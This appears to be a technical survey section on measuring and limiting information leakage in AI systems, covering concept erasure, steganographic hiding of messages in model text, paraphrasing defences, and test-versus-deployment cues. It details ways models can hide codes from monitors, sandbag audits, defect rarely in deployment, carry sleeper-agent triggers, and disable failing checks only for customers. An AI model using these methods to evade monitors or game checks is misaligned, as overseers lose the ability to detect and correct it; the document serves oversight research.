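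When p(a|u) is unknown, the program has to learn a model of it, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate may then no longer be an upper bound. If the learned model ignores u, for instance, real and shuffled pairs score the same and the estimate is zero. The paper proves that the bound still holds if the model is closer, in KL divergence, to the true joint distribution than to one in which A and U are independent. But the difference between those two divergences equals the estimate minus the true information, so nobody can check the condition without already knowing whether the estimate is an upper bound.

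Contrastive estimates use a discriminator that sees an action and K possible values of U, one real and the rest drawn at random, and has to pick out the real one. The best-known version, InfoNCE, can't exceed ln K, because even perfect accuracy with K options demonstrates only that much information. For K = 16, the ceiling is 2.77 nats, or 4 bits. Suppose an agent's text reveals which of a million account numbers is the real one, about 20 bits. If training halved that, the estimate would stay close to 4 bits, so the penalty would barely fall.

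InfoNCE underestimates the information even when the true value is below the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that when the true information is 2 bits, the InfoNCE estimate is at most 1.19 bits with K = 4 and 1.93 bits with K = 64. They add a "none of these" option to the test, so that the discriminator learns the ratio p(a,u)/(p(a)p(u)) itself, whereas InfoNCE learns it only up to an unknown scale factor. The new estimate is the average logarithm of this ratio. It was more accurate in their experiments, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true information.

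The clerk who reports a coin flip correctly nine times in ten reveals 0.53 bits. With unlimited samples, the different methods would give these estimates:

| Method | Estimate in bits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect discriminator | 0.53 | Never too high |
| Discriminator that ignores the report | 0 | Never too high |
| Contrastive test with K = 2 | 0.27 | Never too high |
| KL from a default of 70% heads | 0.66 | Never too low |
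| CLUB, true probabilities | 1.27 | Never too low |
| CLUB, learned model that ignores the coin | 0 | None |

### Erasing a concept from a network's activations

A developer can edit a policy's internal activations to remove the protected variable U, an approach called concept erasure, instead of training the policy to reveal less. If the activations at some layer carry no information about U, then by the data processing inequality, nothing computed from them alone can carry any. The guarantees of concept erasure depend on the kind of probe, meaning a classifier trained to read the concept from the activations.

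*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, cannot beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activations. Its method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. The researchers used it to remove gender from the activations of BERT, a language model, on short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited activations.

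A nonlinear probe can recover a concept that a linear probe can't. Suppose one class has coordinates −1 and 1, and another has −2, 0 and 2. Both average zero, so they satisfy the condition of equal class means, but a probe that ignores the minus signs separates them perfectly. The later layers of a neural network are also nonlinear, so they may recover the concept too. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, since the activations might hold the concept in encrypted form. It also leaves open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

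Later methods try to prevent nonlinear probes from recovering a concept, a problem that *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described as still largely open. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove nonlinear dependence gradually and track how much useful information is lost. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce output independent of the concept and a decoder to reconstruct the original activations from that output and the concept. On the BERT biographies, new classifiers then predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly chance, and profession with about 74%. At the same level of gender leakage, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at 56%, or 61% when it could use the profession labels.

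Simai and colleagues prove that if the encoder's output is independent of the concept across the whole population and the decoder is perfect, no probe can recover the concept and no other information is lost. Independence alone provides the protection, but they note that training on a finite sample isn't guaranteed to achieve it. As evidence that training came close, they report that the probes and statistical tests they tried found little.

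*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even LEACE's linear guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, because LEACE equalises the averages only there. A linear probe trained on that data scores at chance by construction, so its score is no evidence about new data. The paper also reports a test on chest X-rays, where the permitted task was to diagnose a collapsed lung and the protected fact was whether the patient had a chest tube. After erasure, an attacker predicting the tube from the edited activations did worse than one who knew only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the activations still revealed who had a tube.

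He and colleagues prove that when the diagnosis and the protected fact are correlated, no edit can block linear probes for the protected fact both overall and within each diagnosis without also removing everything a linear probe could use for the diagnosis. These two kinds of leak differ in the same way as I(A;U) and I(A;U|X), and a developer has to choose which one to close.

### What a sample can prove

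McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit that applies to every estimator. Take any rule that turns N samples into a number, and suppose that for every possible distribution the number is a valid lower bound on the mutual information at least 99% of the time. Then for N ≥ 50, with a probability of at least 96%, the number is no higher than

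2 ln N + 5 nats

however much information there really is. With a million samples, the limit is about 33 nats, or 47 bits.

The proof relies on rare outcomes. If no rare outcome appears twice among N samples, it's impossible to tell from the samples whether the distribution has a few times N² possible outcomes or vastly more. The smaller distribution's mutual information can't exceed its entropy, which is at most about 2 ln N nats plus a constant. A rule that has to be valid for both distributions therefore can't give a higher value.

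The theorem restricts only methods that guarantee a large amount of information is present. A policy's use of nationality involves about one bit, far below the ceiling. The theorem doesn't cover upper bounds, methods that assume something about the distribution, or estimates without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimate without a guarantee. It fits one model to A alone and another to A given U, then subtracts the second model's loss from the first's. In a test with 106 nats of true information and batches of 128 samples, it gave 104 nats, while a contrastive estimate stayed at ln 128, or 4.85 nats. But on randomly paired news articles, where the true value should be about zero, it gave −2.4 bits. An error of that size hardly matters when measuring 100 bits, but it is too large to show that a policy reveals less than one bit.

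Oversight needs the opposite guarantee, that the information is small. For open-ended actions, no sample can provide that guarantee without further assumptions. Suppose a model can word a summary in a trillion equally good ways, and a random table assigns half of the wordings to each nationality. Anyone with the table can tell the nationality from a single summary. But in 10,000 summaries, almost certainly no wording appears twice, so the data look the same as they would if wording and nationality were unrelated. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that accurate estimation from samples is also impossible in general for continuous variables.

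Estimating the information is manageable when there are few possible actions. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) derives intervals for variables with a limited number of values, and the number of samples needed for an interval of a given width. As a rough illustration, suppose two groups each have 5,000 applicants for a loan, and the lender approves exactly half of each group. The true approval rates could still differ by about two percentage points, in which case each decision would leak about 0.0003 bits about the applicant's group.

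A developer can therefore make leakage easier to certify by limiting the possible outputs. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) restricts the encoder to a limited set of outputs, then computes a high-confidence upper bound on the unfairness of any classifier that uses them. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) also gives bounds that cover every later classifier. In the loan task where the model leaked nationality through its tone, replacing the free-text summary with three yes-or-no boxes would leave only eight possible messages to count and cap the leakage at 3 bits.

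To measure use rather than leakage, the program can again swap "Welsh" for "English" in the file and compare how probable the model makes the same summary in each case. Bayes' rule then gives exactly what the summary reveals about nationality to someone who knows the rest of the file, however long or well disguised the text is. If the two nationalities are equally likely, the result for each summary lies between 0 and 1 bit. With 10,000 sampled summaries, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that I(A;U|X) is at most 0.015 bits above the measured average. This method detects even the random table, but it covers only files like those in the sample and only the word the program swapped.

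### Auditing a trained policy

Where the probabilities can't settle the matter, these results suggest an audit along the following lines:

1. Freeze the policy and collect its behaviour on new inputs, including whole sequences of actions if the observer can record them.
2. Train several new discriminators from scratch, larger than the ones used in training and of different types. *F-BLEAU* (2019) explains that no leakage estimator can converge faster than all others on every distribution, so there is no single best choice.
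3. Test them on data that neither they nor the policy trained on, both overall and among cases with the same permitted inputs.
4. Ask indirect questions too. In the rerun of the loan task, models that couldn't name the applicant's nationality from the summary could still predict the biased decision.
5. Repeat the test with shuffled labels, which should give zero, and with a policy trained to leak a known amount, which the discriminators should detect.

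If a discriminator beats chance by more than sampling error can explain, the policy leaks information, and the discriminator's average log loss gives a lower bound on I(A;U) in bits. If every discriminator fails on the policy but detects the planted leak, the developer can conclude that decoders of these types, trained on this much data, can extract little from the policy's behaviour on similar inputs. This is evidence about usable information, but it sets no upper limit on I(A;U), so a stronger decoder or an observer who knows the code might still succeed.

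The result also applies only to the frozen policy. If the developer responds to a failed audit by training the policy against the audit's discriminators, the policy can learn to evade those too, and the next audit will need new ones.

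## Hidden messages in a model's text

Unlike encryption, steganography hides the existence of a message rather than its content. In the standard setting, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described in 1984, two prisoners are allowed to write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and separates them at the first sign of a secret message. In AI oversight, the monitor is the warden, and the prisoners may be two agents that exchange messages or a single model that writes out its reasoning and then acts on it.

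### Security as closeness to ordinary text

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two explanations of a letter: either it is ordinary, or it carries a hidden message. The warden knows how the hiding scheme works, but not the secret key that the prisoners share. Let P_C be the distribution of ordinary letters and P_S the distribution of letters with hidden messages, averaged over messages and keys. The scheme is ε-secure if

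KL(P_C ‖ P_S) ≤ ε

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero.

A small ε limits every possible detector. If the warden never accuses an innocent prisoner, the chance of missing a hidden message is at least 2^(−ε), with ε in bits. At 0.1 bits, the warden misses at least 93% of hidden messages. The divergence adds up across independent letters, so if a prisoner hides messages in 100 of them, it reaches 10 bits, and the guaranteed minimum chance of escaping notice falls to about one in a thousand.

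The definition puts no limit on the length of the message. Suppose a report has 100 places where ordinary writers choose between two wordings, such as "so" and "therefore", as if by flipping a fair coin. The sender turns the message into 100 bits, XORs each with one bit of a random key that only the receiver shares, and uses the results to choose the wordings. To anyone without the key, the choices still look like 100 fair coin flips, so the divergence is exactly zero, yet the text carries 100 bits, enough for a 30-digit number. The capacity is lower where one wording is more common. If writers choose it nine times in ten, each place has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so 100 such places can carry at most 47 bits.

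This is a version of Cachin's example, the one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message. It works only if ordinary text contains that much randomness. A string of random digits is perfectly secure if innocent letters are also strings of random digits, but as Cachin remarks, "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption".

A penalty on this divergence therefore limits how detectable a hidden message is without limiting its length, and if anything it trains a model to hide its messages better.

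The usual penalty for departing from a reference model is stricter in one respect, because it compares the two models prompt by prompt. Suppose a prompt contains a secret, and the model always encodes it in the same 100 word choices. If the reference model would make all of those choices with probability 2^(−100), the penalty is 100 bits. But the penalty applies at the same rate to changes that improve the answer, so a weight low enough to let the model learn useful things also lets it hide some information.

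The prompt-by-prompt penalty also misses messages that don't come from the prompt. Two copies of a payments agent could agree on one of 1,024 accounts by using ten random choices between two wordings to select it. The first copy writes exactly as the reference model would, so the penalty on its text is zero, and the second copy works out the account from the wordings.

### Secrets with and without a name

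A leakage or use penalty can limit the capacity of a hidden channel, as long as the developer can specify the secret. If the secret is an account number, the training program can replace it with another, as with nationality in the loan file, and measure the leak without deciphering the code.

But the agent might instead hide other facts in its text, such as that it skipped a security check or that an auditor has been asking questions. The program can't vary these facts unless someone has listed them. The developer also can't penalize everything in the text that depends on the prompt, since a useful answer has to depend on the question.

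The alternative is to limit how freely the model can word its reports. A trusted program could rewrite every report in standard language, always using "so" and never "therefore", which would remove all 100 bits in the example. But many near-synonyms differ slightly in meaning, so a standard vocabulary makes the text less precise. It also makes training less effective, because reinforcement learning improves a model by comparing varied attempts.

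Even then, the model chooses what to mention. If ten facts about an invoice are optional, the model can hide ten bits in its choice of which to include. A form with yes-or-no boxes can replace a loan summary, but nobody can design one in advance for reasoning about an unfamiliar programming problem. AISI lists it as an open problem whether theory can usefully bound how much a model can hide in natural language.

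### Information that a reader can use

Cachin's warden has unlimited computing power, and a real monitor doesn't. Suppose someone enciphers a message of 1,000 random bits with a 128-bit key. Anyone with the key can recover the message, so at most 128 bits of uncertainty remain once the ciphertext is known. The ciphertext therefore carries at least 872 bits of information about the message, even for someone without the key. But extracting it would mean trying 2^128 keys, which no real reader can do. (The one-time pad is different. Without its key, the ciphertext carries no information about the message at all.)

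Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the reader's limits into account. Let V be the set of decoders that the reader is able to run. The usable information that a text Z gives about a target Y is

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

Here H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average of −log p(Y) that any decoder in V achieves given Z, where p(Y) is the probability the decoder assigns to the true value of Y. H_V(Y) is the same quantity without Z. If V contains every possible decoder, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only programs that run in a reasonable time, the ciphertext has almost no usable information.

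Usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality. Undoing a letter-substitution cipher adds no Shannon information to a text, but it makes the text intelligible to someone who couldn't have deciphered it. So even if one reader extracts nothing from a text, another who processes it first may extract a great deal.

### The steganographic gap

Cachin's definition is hard to apply to a model's reasoning because nobody knows the distribution of ordinary reasoning. Anwar and colleagues point out that collecting examples of innocent reasoning requires already knowing which examples are innocent. Models also differ in how they write, and odd phrases may be harmless by-products of training.

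They propose to look at what the text lets a reader do. If a model's reasoning contains hidden hints for passing a difficult test, a reader with the code should pass more often than an equally able reader without it. They call the first reader the receiver and the second the sentinel. Both attempt an auditing task with a known right answer Y, first from the context X alone and then with the text Z as well. The gain for each reader is

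I(Z→Y|X) = (best score with X and Z) − (best score with X alone)

This is usable information with log loss replaced by whatever score the auditor cares about, such as accuracy. The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's. Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap,

1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver

which is zero if both readers gain equally and 1 if only the receiver gains anything.

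In one experiment, the researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to keep track of a coin through a series of flips. One copy reasoned in plain words, a second used one code word for each side of the coin, and a third used two for each side. The auditing task was to name the final side. The third copy's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 0.52 and the second copy's by 0.37, so the normalised gap is

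1 − 0.37/0.52 = 0.29

With the plain-speaking copy as sentinel, the gap was 0.92. When the second copy wrote and the plain-speaking copy read, the gap was 0.70. The sentinel was missing two code words in both this last case and the first, yet the gap was more than twice as large in the last. Perhaps a reader who knows half of a code can guess the rest. An auditor has to measure how well a sentinel reads a text and can't infer it from the number of code words the sentinel doesn't know.

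Cachin's definition is a special case. Suppose the auditing task is to distinguish text with hidden messages from ordinary text, half the texts are of each kind, and the receiver always succeeds. The normalised gap is then 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A perfectly secure scheme has a gap of 1. On other tasks, the two approaches can disagree, because the gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, not how much there is. For example, one bit that determines whether a payment goes through can produce a large gap, while a long serial number with no use produces none.

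### Testing the measure on planted codes

Anwar and colleagues first checked that the gap rises with the strength of the encoding. Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning on three sets of problems. The receiver saw the reasoning in plain text, while the sentinel, another copy of the same model, saw it with a random share of the words in a simple cipher. Their figures give these normalised gaps:

| Words in cipher | Coin flips | School mathematics | Harder exam questions |
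|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The design nearly guarantees the values at the two ends of the table, but the steady rise between them suggests that the measure can compare codes as well as detect them.

In a second test, the result depended on the auditing task. The researchers used a cipher that changed letters but not digits, and planted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" in half of the reasoning. On the exam questions, with every word in cipher, a sentinel that had to give the answer gained almost as much as the receiver (0.24 against 0.27), because it could still read the numbers. A sentinel that had to detect whether the reasoning mentioned a test gained nothing, while the receiver gained 0.37. The gap for the same text was therefore about 0.1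 on the first task and 1 on the second.

In a third test, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it planted a flaw in a program that a secret input would trigger. The auditing task was to recover that input from the reasoning. With GPT-5 as the sentinel, the normalised gap rose from 0.32 after 2,000 training examples to 0.65 after 5,000 and 1.00 after 6,000. With the original GPT-4.1 as the sentinel, it rose only from −0.11 to 0.20.

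GPT-5 is the stronger model, but it often returned an empty reply when given the cipher, possibly because of its safety training. The gap of 1.00 is also less impressive than it looks, because the receiver itself recovered the secret from only 24% of the texts at that stage, down from 87% after 5,000 examples.

On the coin task, the researchers made the sentinel keep reasoning about the suspicious text before it answered. The longer it reasoned, the more often it worked out the code words, and the smaller the gap became. An auditor who measures a large gap after a quick reading should therefore let the sentinel reason for longer before concluding that the text hides something.

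### Paraphrasing

A monitor that can't read a code may still be able to destroy it by having another model reword the text before anyone acts on it. In the example with 100 free wordings, a paraphraser that makes its own random choice of wording at each place removes the whole message.

Hidden messages can partly survive real paraphrasing. In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026), a language model rewrote sentences so that each one suggested one of eight ideas, which is 3 bits per sentence. A second model identified the right idea 95.7% of the time before paraphrasing and 54.8% afterward, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Shportko estimates that paraphrasing reduced the capacity from about 39 bits per kilobyte of text to 14. At that rate, half a page of paraphrased text could still identify one bank account in a million.

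How much survives depends on where the message lies. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to encode an applicant's nationality in loan summaries in six ways, and to make the loan decision from the summary. They then reworded the summaries with a light paraphraser and a heavy one. The heavy one had instructions to disrupt every possible code while keeping the meaning. The model's decisions were right this often:

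| Where the code lies (two codes each) | No paraphrasing | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Words and grammar | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The last row is the hardest to improve. If the model encodes the message in its choice of which facts to present favourably, a paraphraser that preserves the summary's meaning also preserves the message.

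The heavy paraphraser also damaged the content. A language model that compared the texts found significant changes in 16% of the summaries. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses. When the summaries had no hidden code, a reader correctly rejected 67% of bad applications without heavy paraphrasing and 59% with it, because the new wording made the warning signs less clear.

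These results cast doubt on a test that Anthropic has used to look for encoded reasoning in its models. The company takes reasoning from a model that has been through reinforcement learning, paraphrases it, and trains one copy of the original base model on the paraphrases and another on the unaltered text. If the first copy performs worse, the paraphrasing may have removed hidden content, or it may have damaged the reasoning itself. If both copies perform equally well, the reasoning may contain no code, or a code may have survived the paraphrasing. Because the six codes were simple and planted, Anwar and colleagues' results show that paraphrasing can fail but don't show how often it fails on codes that arise by themselves.

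A developer can instead train the paraphraser to make the hidden content readable. Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for rewording the coin-task reasoning so that it helped the sentinel as much as the receiver. They also penalised the model whenever the receiver gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly from the original text. Without this penalty, the model could have closed the gap between receiver and sentinel by writing nonsense that helped neither.

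| | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Paraphraser trained without the gap reward | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Paraphraser trained to shrink the gap | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The trained paraphraser turned the code words back into plain language. Both paraphrasers had instructions to remove any code words, but only the one with the gap reward learned to do it. The training requires access to the receiver, and a receiver that acted as if it did not understand the text would give the paraphraser little to learn from.

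### When the gap is wrong

To measure the gap, an auditor must be able to intercept the text, show it to both readers, and safely observe what each does with it. This is usually possible with a model's reasoning, because the auditor can run the model in a sealed test environment.

The test also detects a hidden message only if it affects the receiver's answers during the test, so it would miss an instruction to act next month. Anwar and colleagues prove a more general version of this using the XOR trick. Suppose the hidden message is the right answer XOR a random bit W that is available only in deployment. During the test, the receiver can decode the message but can't use it without W, so the gap is zero. In deployment, the receiver combines the message with W to get the answer. W could be any detail of the live environment that the auditor failed to reproduce.

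They also prove that for any finite list of auditing tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them. But such a message has to be useless for every task on the list, so an auditor who fears fraud, sabotage and password theft can test for each. Every added task leaves fewer messages that go undetected.

The readers must also be well matched. If a text is a noisy clue about a coin flip and contains no code, a receiver that can interpret the clue is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel that can't is right 50% of the time, so the gap is still 0.19. A mismatch can also make the gap negative. On school mathematics, the small Qwen2.5-3B could solve so few problems by itself that it gained more from plain reasoning than the larger model that wrote the reasoning. The resulting negative gap could mask a weak code.

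Even a sentinel of the right ability may be unfamiliar with the style of the text. For one of the formatting codes in the loan summaries, the sentinel's accuracy was 48%, although it should have reached about 70% using the applicants' finances alone. When the researchers asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, and much of the apparent gap disappeared. Trying several sentinels helps, because a gap that persists with all of them is less likely to be caused by a mismatch.

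Finally, a receiver that detects the audit can do badly on purpose, which shrinks its measured gain and therefore the gap. To hide the code without drawing attention, it would have to do about as badly as the sentinel. That is harder, but still possible, if the auditor doesn't reveal which sentinel it is using.

### What 2026 models can hide

Researchers planted or rewarded the codes in all these tests because they could not rely on current models to produce good ones unprompted. Two studies from 2026 measured how well models hide messages when told to.

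In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) distinguishes hiding a message from reasoning in secret. Secret reasoning is harder because the model has to work through a problem while hiding each step in text about something else. Karpov gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, problems that they could usually solve by reasoning openly but not by answering immediately. Each model had to solve the problem covertly while answering an unrelated question.

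An attempt counted as a success only if the answer was right, a monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 full stops. No model succeeded in more than 11% of attempts on any type of problem, and most scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems after writing full stops but not by covert reasoning, and none the other way round.

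Models did better at hiding a sequence they already had. Karpov tested 34 models, and Claude Opus 4.5 hid eight separate digits without error in every trial. No model hid a sequence of 16 or more digits without error. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not notice the hidden digits. Average accuracy rose from 0.43 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.55 for Opus 4.5, which suggests that the skill grows with general ability. The newer GPT-5 models did worse than GPT-4.1, but they refused more often, so their scores are weak evidence of what they could do.

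*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) examined 7,200 texts in which three smaller models had tried to hide a short message under one of six rules. The usual test is whether the model can read its own message back. Under one rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so for 331 of 400 texts, although the researchers' original checking program found no code in any of them. The model had found ways to apply the rule that its instructions didn't spell out. The usual test also missed successful hiding in 168 cases, where an improved program could reconstruct the message from the text but the model could not.

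The choice of sentinel matters because models differ widely in how many hidden messages they recover. Given the same 158 texts and the same rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only one. On another set of 72 texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 5 messages at first and 57 after the researchers explained where to look. A model that fails to decode a text may therefore only need a hint.

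Some of Gemini's success probably came from guessing. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of a hidden message, Gemini still returned the original word in 44 of 58 cases and the altered word in only four. It may have recognised part of the word and filled in the rest.

Neither study tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so the failures they observed are weak evidence about what those models can do. Training can also produce codes that nobody asked for. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, the model first conveyed nationality through a tone that any reader could interpret. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model switched to a private code after much longer training, which gave it an advantage over an untrained copy.

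## Cues that tell a model it is being tested

An agent can also evade oversight without hiding anything in its text. One example is the coding agent that disables failing checks only when its folder seems to belong to a customer. A monitor could read every word of its test transcripts and find only good work. The developer needs to limit how much the agent's actions depend on whether it is in a test.

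### Separating the cue from the task

Let R be the regime, either test or deployment, and let A be the agent's action. Requiring I(A;R) = 0 is too strict, because test tasks differ from customers' tasks, and an agent that does as asked will act differently in the two regimes. A use penalty would hold the agent's input X fixed, but if X is the whole prompt, including the folder name, then I(A;R|X) is zero for every policy. The agent can learn about the regime only from its prompt, so once the prompt is fixed, the regime has no further effect on the action. An agent that disables checks only for customers would therefore incur no penalty.

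The developer therefore has to split the prompt into the task T, which may guide the action, and the cue C, which may not. Here T is the faulty program and the request to fix it, and C is the folder name. The quantity to limit is I(A;R|T). Because the agent sees only T and C, the data processing inequality gives two ceilings for it:

I(A;R|T) ≤ I(C;R|T)

I(A;R|T) ≤ I(A;C|T)

Test designers can lower I(C;R|T), the information the cue reveals about the regime, by making tests look like real use. Training can lower I(A;C|T), which is how much the agent uses the cue. The training program can measure this use by renaming the folder and comparing the agent's action probabilities under both names, much as it could swap "Welsh" for "English" in the loan files.

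Both ceilings hold only if C contains every cue. The developer can easily swap a folder name but not an oddly tidy request, and any cue left in T counts as part of the task. If high-stakes requests occur only in tests, T alone determines R, so the penalty is zero, as it was when every foreign applicant had a foreign phone number. Training also usually contains only cues that suggest deployment, not real deployment, so the penalty can make the agent indifferent to those cues but not to deployment itself.

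### How far behaviour can differ

A small amount of information allows only a limited difference in behaviour. Suppose tests and deployments are equally common, and the same loss, between 0 and 1, scores each action in both. Let P and Q be the distributions of actions in tests and deployments, and M their average.

1. The average loss can differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P,Q).
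2. I(A;R) is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M).
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that KL(P‖M) ≥ 2·TV(P,M)² in nats. M lies halfway between P and Q, so TV(P,M) is half of TV(P,Q), and each divergence is at least TV(P,Q)²/2.
4. So I(A;R) ≥ TV(P,Q)²/2, which rearranges to

difference in average loss ≤ √(2·I(A;R))

At 0.01 nats the difference is at most 0.14. An agent that takes a shortcut in 43% of tests and 57% of deployments comes very close to this limit, with a difference of 0.14 at 0.0098 nats. The bound also holds with the task fixed, using I(A;R|T), if both regimes are equally common for each task.

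*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a similar bound, B·√(2·I(Z;R)), where B is the largest possible loss and Z is everything the agent observes. (The paper's appendix derives twice this bound and then drops the factor of 2. The smaller bound is correct for a loss between 0 and B.) I(Z;R) measures how recognisable the tests are, not how much the agent's actions depend on recognising them, so training the model to ignore the cues wouldn't lower the bound. For tests that any model can spot, I(Z;R) is close to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the bound is about 1.18·B, which is more than the largest possible difference.

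Santos-Grueiro also allows the loss to differ between regimes, and then the bound fails. An agent that deletes a database whenever it gets the chance behaves identically in both regimes, so I(A;R) is zero. But the deletion does serious harm in a live system and none in a sandbox.

### One defection in a thousand

The bound is much less reassuring when the harm is rare and severe. Suppose an agent never misbehaves in tests but sabotages one deployment in 1,000. Its actions reveal only about 0.0005 bits of information on whether it is being tested. Even a strict-sounding budget of 0.01 bits per decision would allow sabotage in one deployment out of 50.

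A penalty per bit handles this better than a budget does. Each act of sabotage uses about one bit of information, so a penalty per bit larger than the reward from the sabotage would make it unprofitable, as in the earlier problem where one context came up nine times in ten. But such a small amount of information is hard to measure. In the loan example, 10,000 sampled summaries gave a margin of 0.015 bits, 30 times the entire amount to be measured here. To shrink the margin to 0.0005 bits by the same inequality, the program would need about nine million samples.

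Looking for the sabotage itself would take less testing. About 4,600 trials would have a 99% chance of including at least one case if the agent mistook them for real deployments, but someone would still have to recognise the sabotage. If the agent waits for a cue that no trial contains, no number of trials will reveal the sabotage.

### Regime-blind fine-tuning

A developer who can't list the cues may still be able to label whole prompts as test or deployment. Regime-blind fine-tuning, Santos-Grueiro's method, uses only those labels and applies the penalty to the model's activations instead of its actions. For each batch of examples, the training program

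1. runs the model and records the activation at the last token after the final layer, just upstream of the choice of the next word;
2. trains a probe, a small two-layer network, to guess the regime from that activation;
3. updates the model to do its task well and, by gradient reversal, to make the probe fail, with a weight α on making the probe fail.

The experiments used two open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Santos-Grueiro raised α steadily from zero over 80 training steps to find where behaviour changed, and planned a second phase of retraining from scratch at fixed values of α.

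None of the three cases involves a real test. In each, a short piece of text stands in for the regime. For sycophancy, it was the user's biography, and half of the 120 training examples taught the model to tell a flat-earther that the Earth is flat. For the sleeper agent, a model with a hidden trigger, it was the year: the model wrote an ordinary database query for 2025 and added a command that deletes a table for 2026. For data leakage, it was a debug tag that made the model print a secret key. (The training examples listed for this case contain only harmless answers, so it is unclear where the model learned the key.)

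| Case | Model | Weight α at which the bad behaviour stopped | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Qwen | About 1.0 | Near chance from about 0.5 |
| Sycophancy | Llama | About 0.375, but it returned at higher weights | Near chance only at much higher weights |
| Sleeper agent | Qwen | Never, up to 1.0 | Stayed near perfect |
| Sleeper agent | Llama | 0.56 to 0.75, then it returned | No clear fall to chance |
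| Data leakage | Qwen | About 0.83 | Fell to chance at the same point |
| Data leakage | Llama | 0.44 to 0.63, then it returned and stopped again | Rose and fell |

The method worked as intended only for data leakage in Qwen, where the cue and the behaviour disappeared together. In Qwen's sycophancy test, the probe failed long before the behaviour changed, so the model was still using a cue that the probe could no longer detect. The Llama sleeper agent stopped deleting tables even though, according to the paper, the probe could still detect the year. This result is less certain because the caption of one graph puts that probe near chance. Santos-Grueiro suggests that when a behaviour returns under more pressure, the model may have found another way to encode the cue.

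The sharp transitions are less informative than they look. Each rate comes from a fixed prompt to which the model always gave its most probable answer, so the rate could only be 0% or 100%. The weight α also rose with every step, so the scan can't separate the effect of a higher weight from that of longer training. The retraining phase could have separated them, but the representative weight listed for Qwen's sycophancy is 0.06, far below the 1.0 at which the scan showed the change.

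In all three cases the cue was a few characters long. The program could have run each prompt with both versions of the cue and penalised the difference between the answers, which would have measured the use of the cue directly. Probes are unreliable, so they are worth using only when nobody can write down the cue.

### What gives a test away

Real test cues are more varied. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish environment-driven awareness, caused by an unconvincing setting such as obviously invented tool outputs, from task-driven awareness, caused by the request itself. To separate the two, they summarised tasks from records of AISI staff using the coding assistant Claude Code and ran the same tasks in a simulated environment. They then showed models a real and a simulated transcript and asked which came from a test. Most models did no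 better than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

The result changed when the simulated task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. Every model that judged these transcripts found them more test-like than transcripts of real use, often because the stakes were unusually high. The task therefore revealed a lot about whether the model was being tested, even though the setting revealed little when the task was held fixed.

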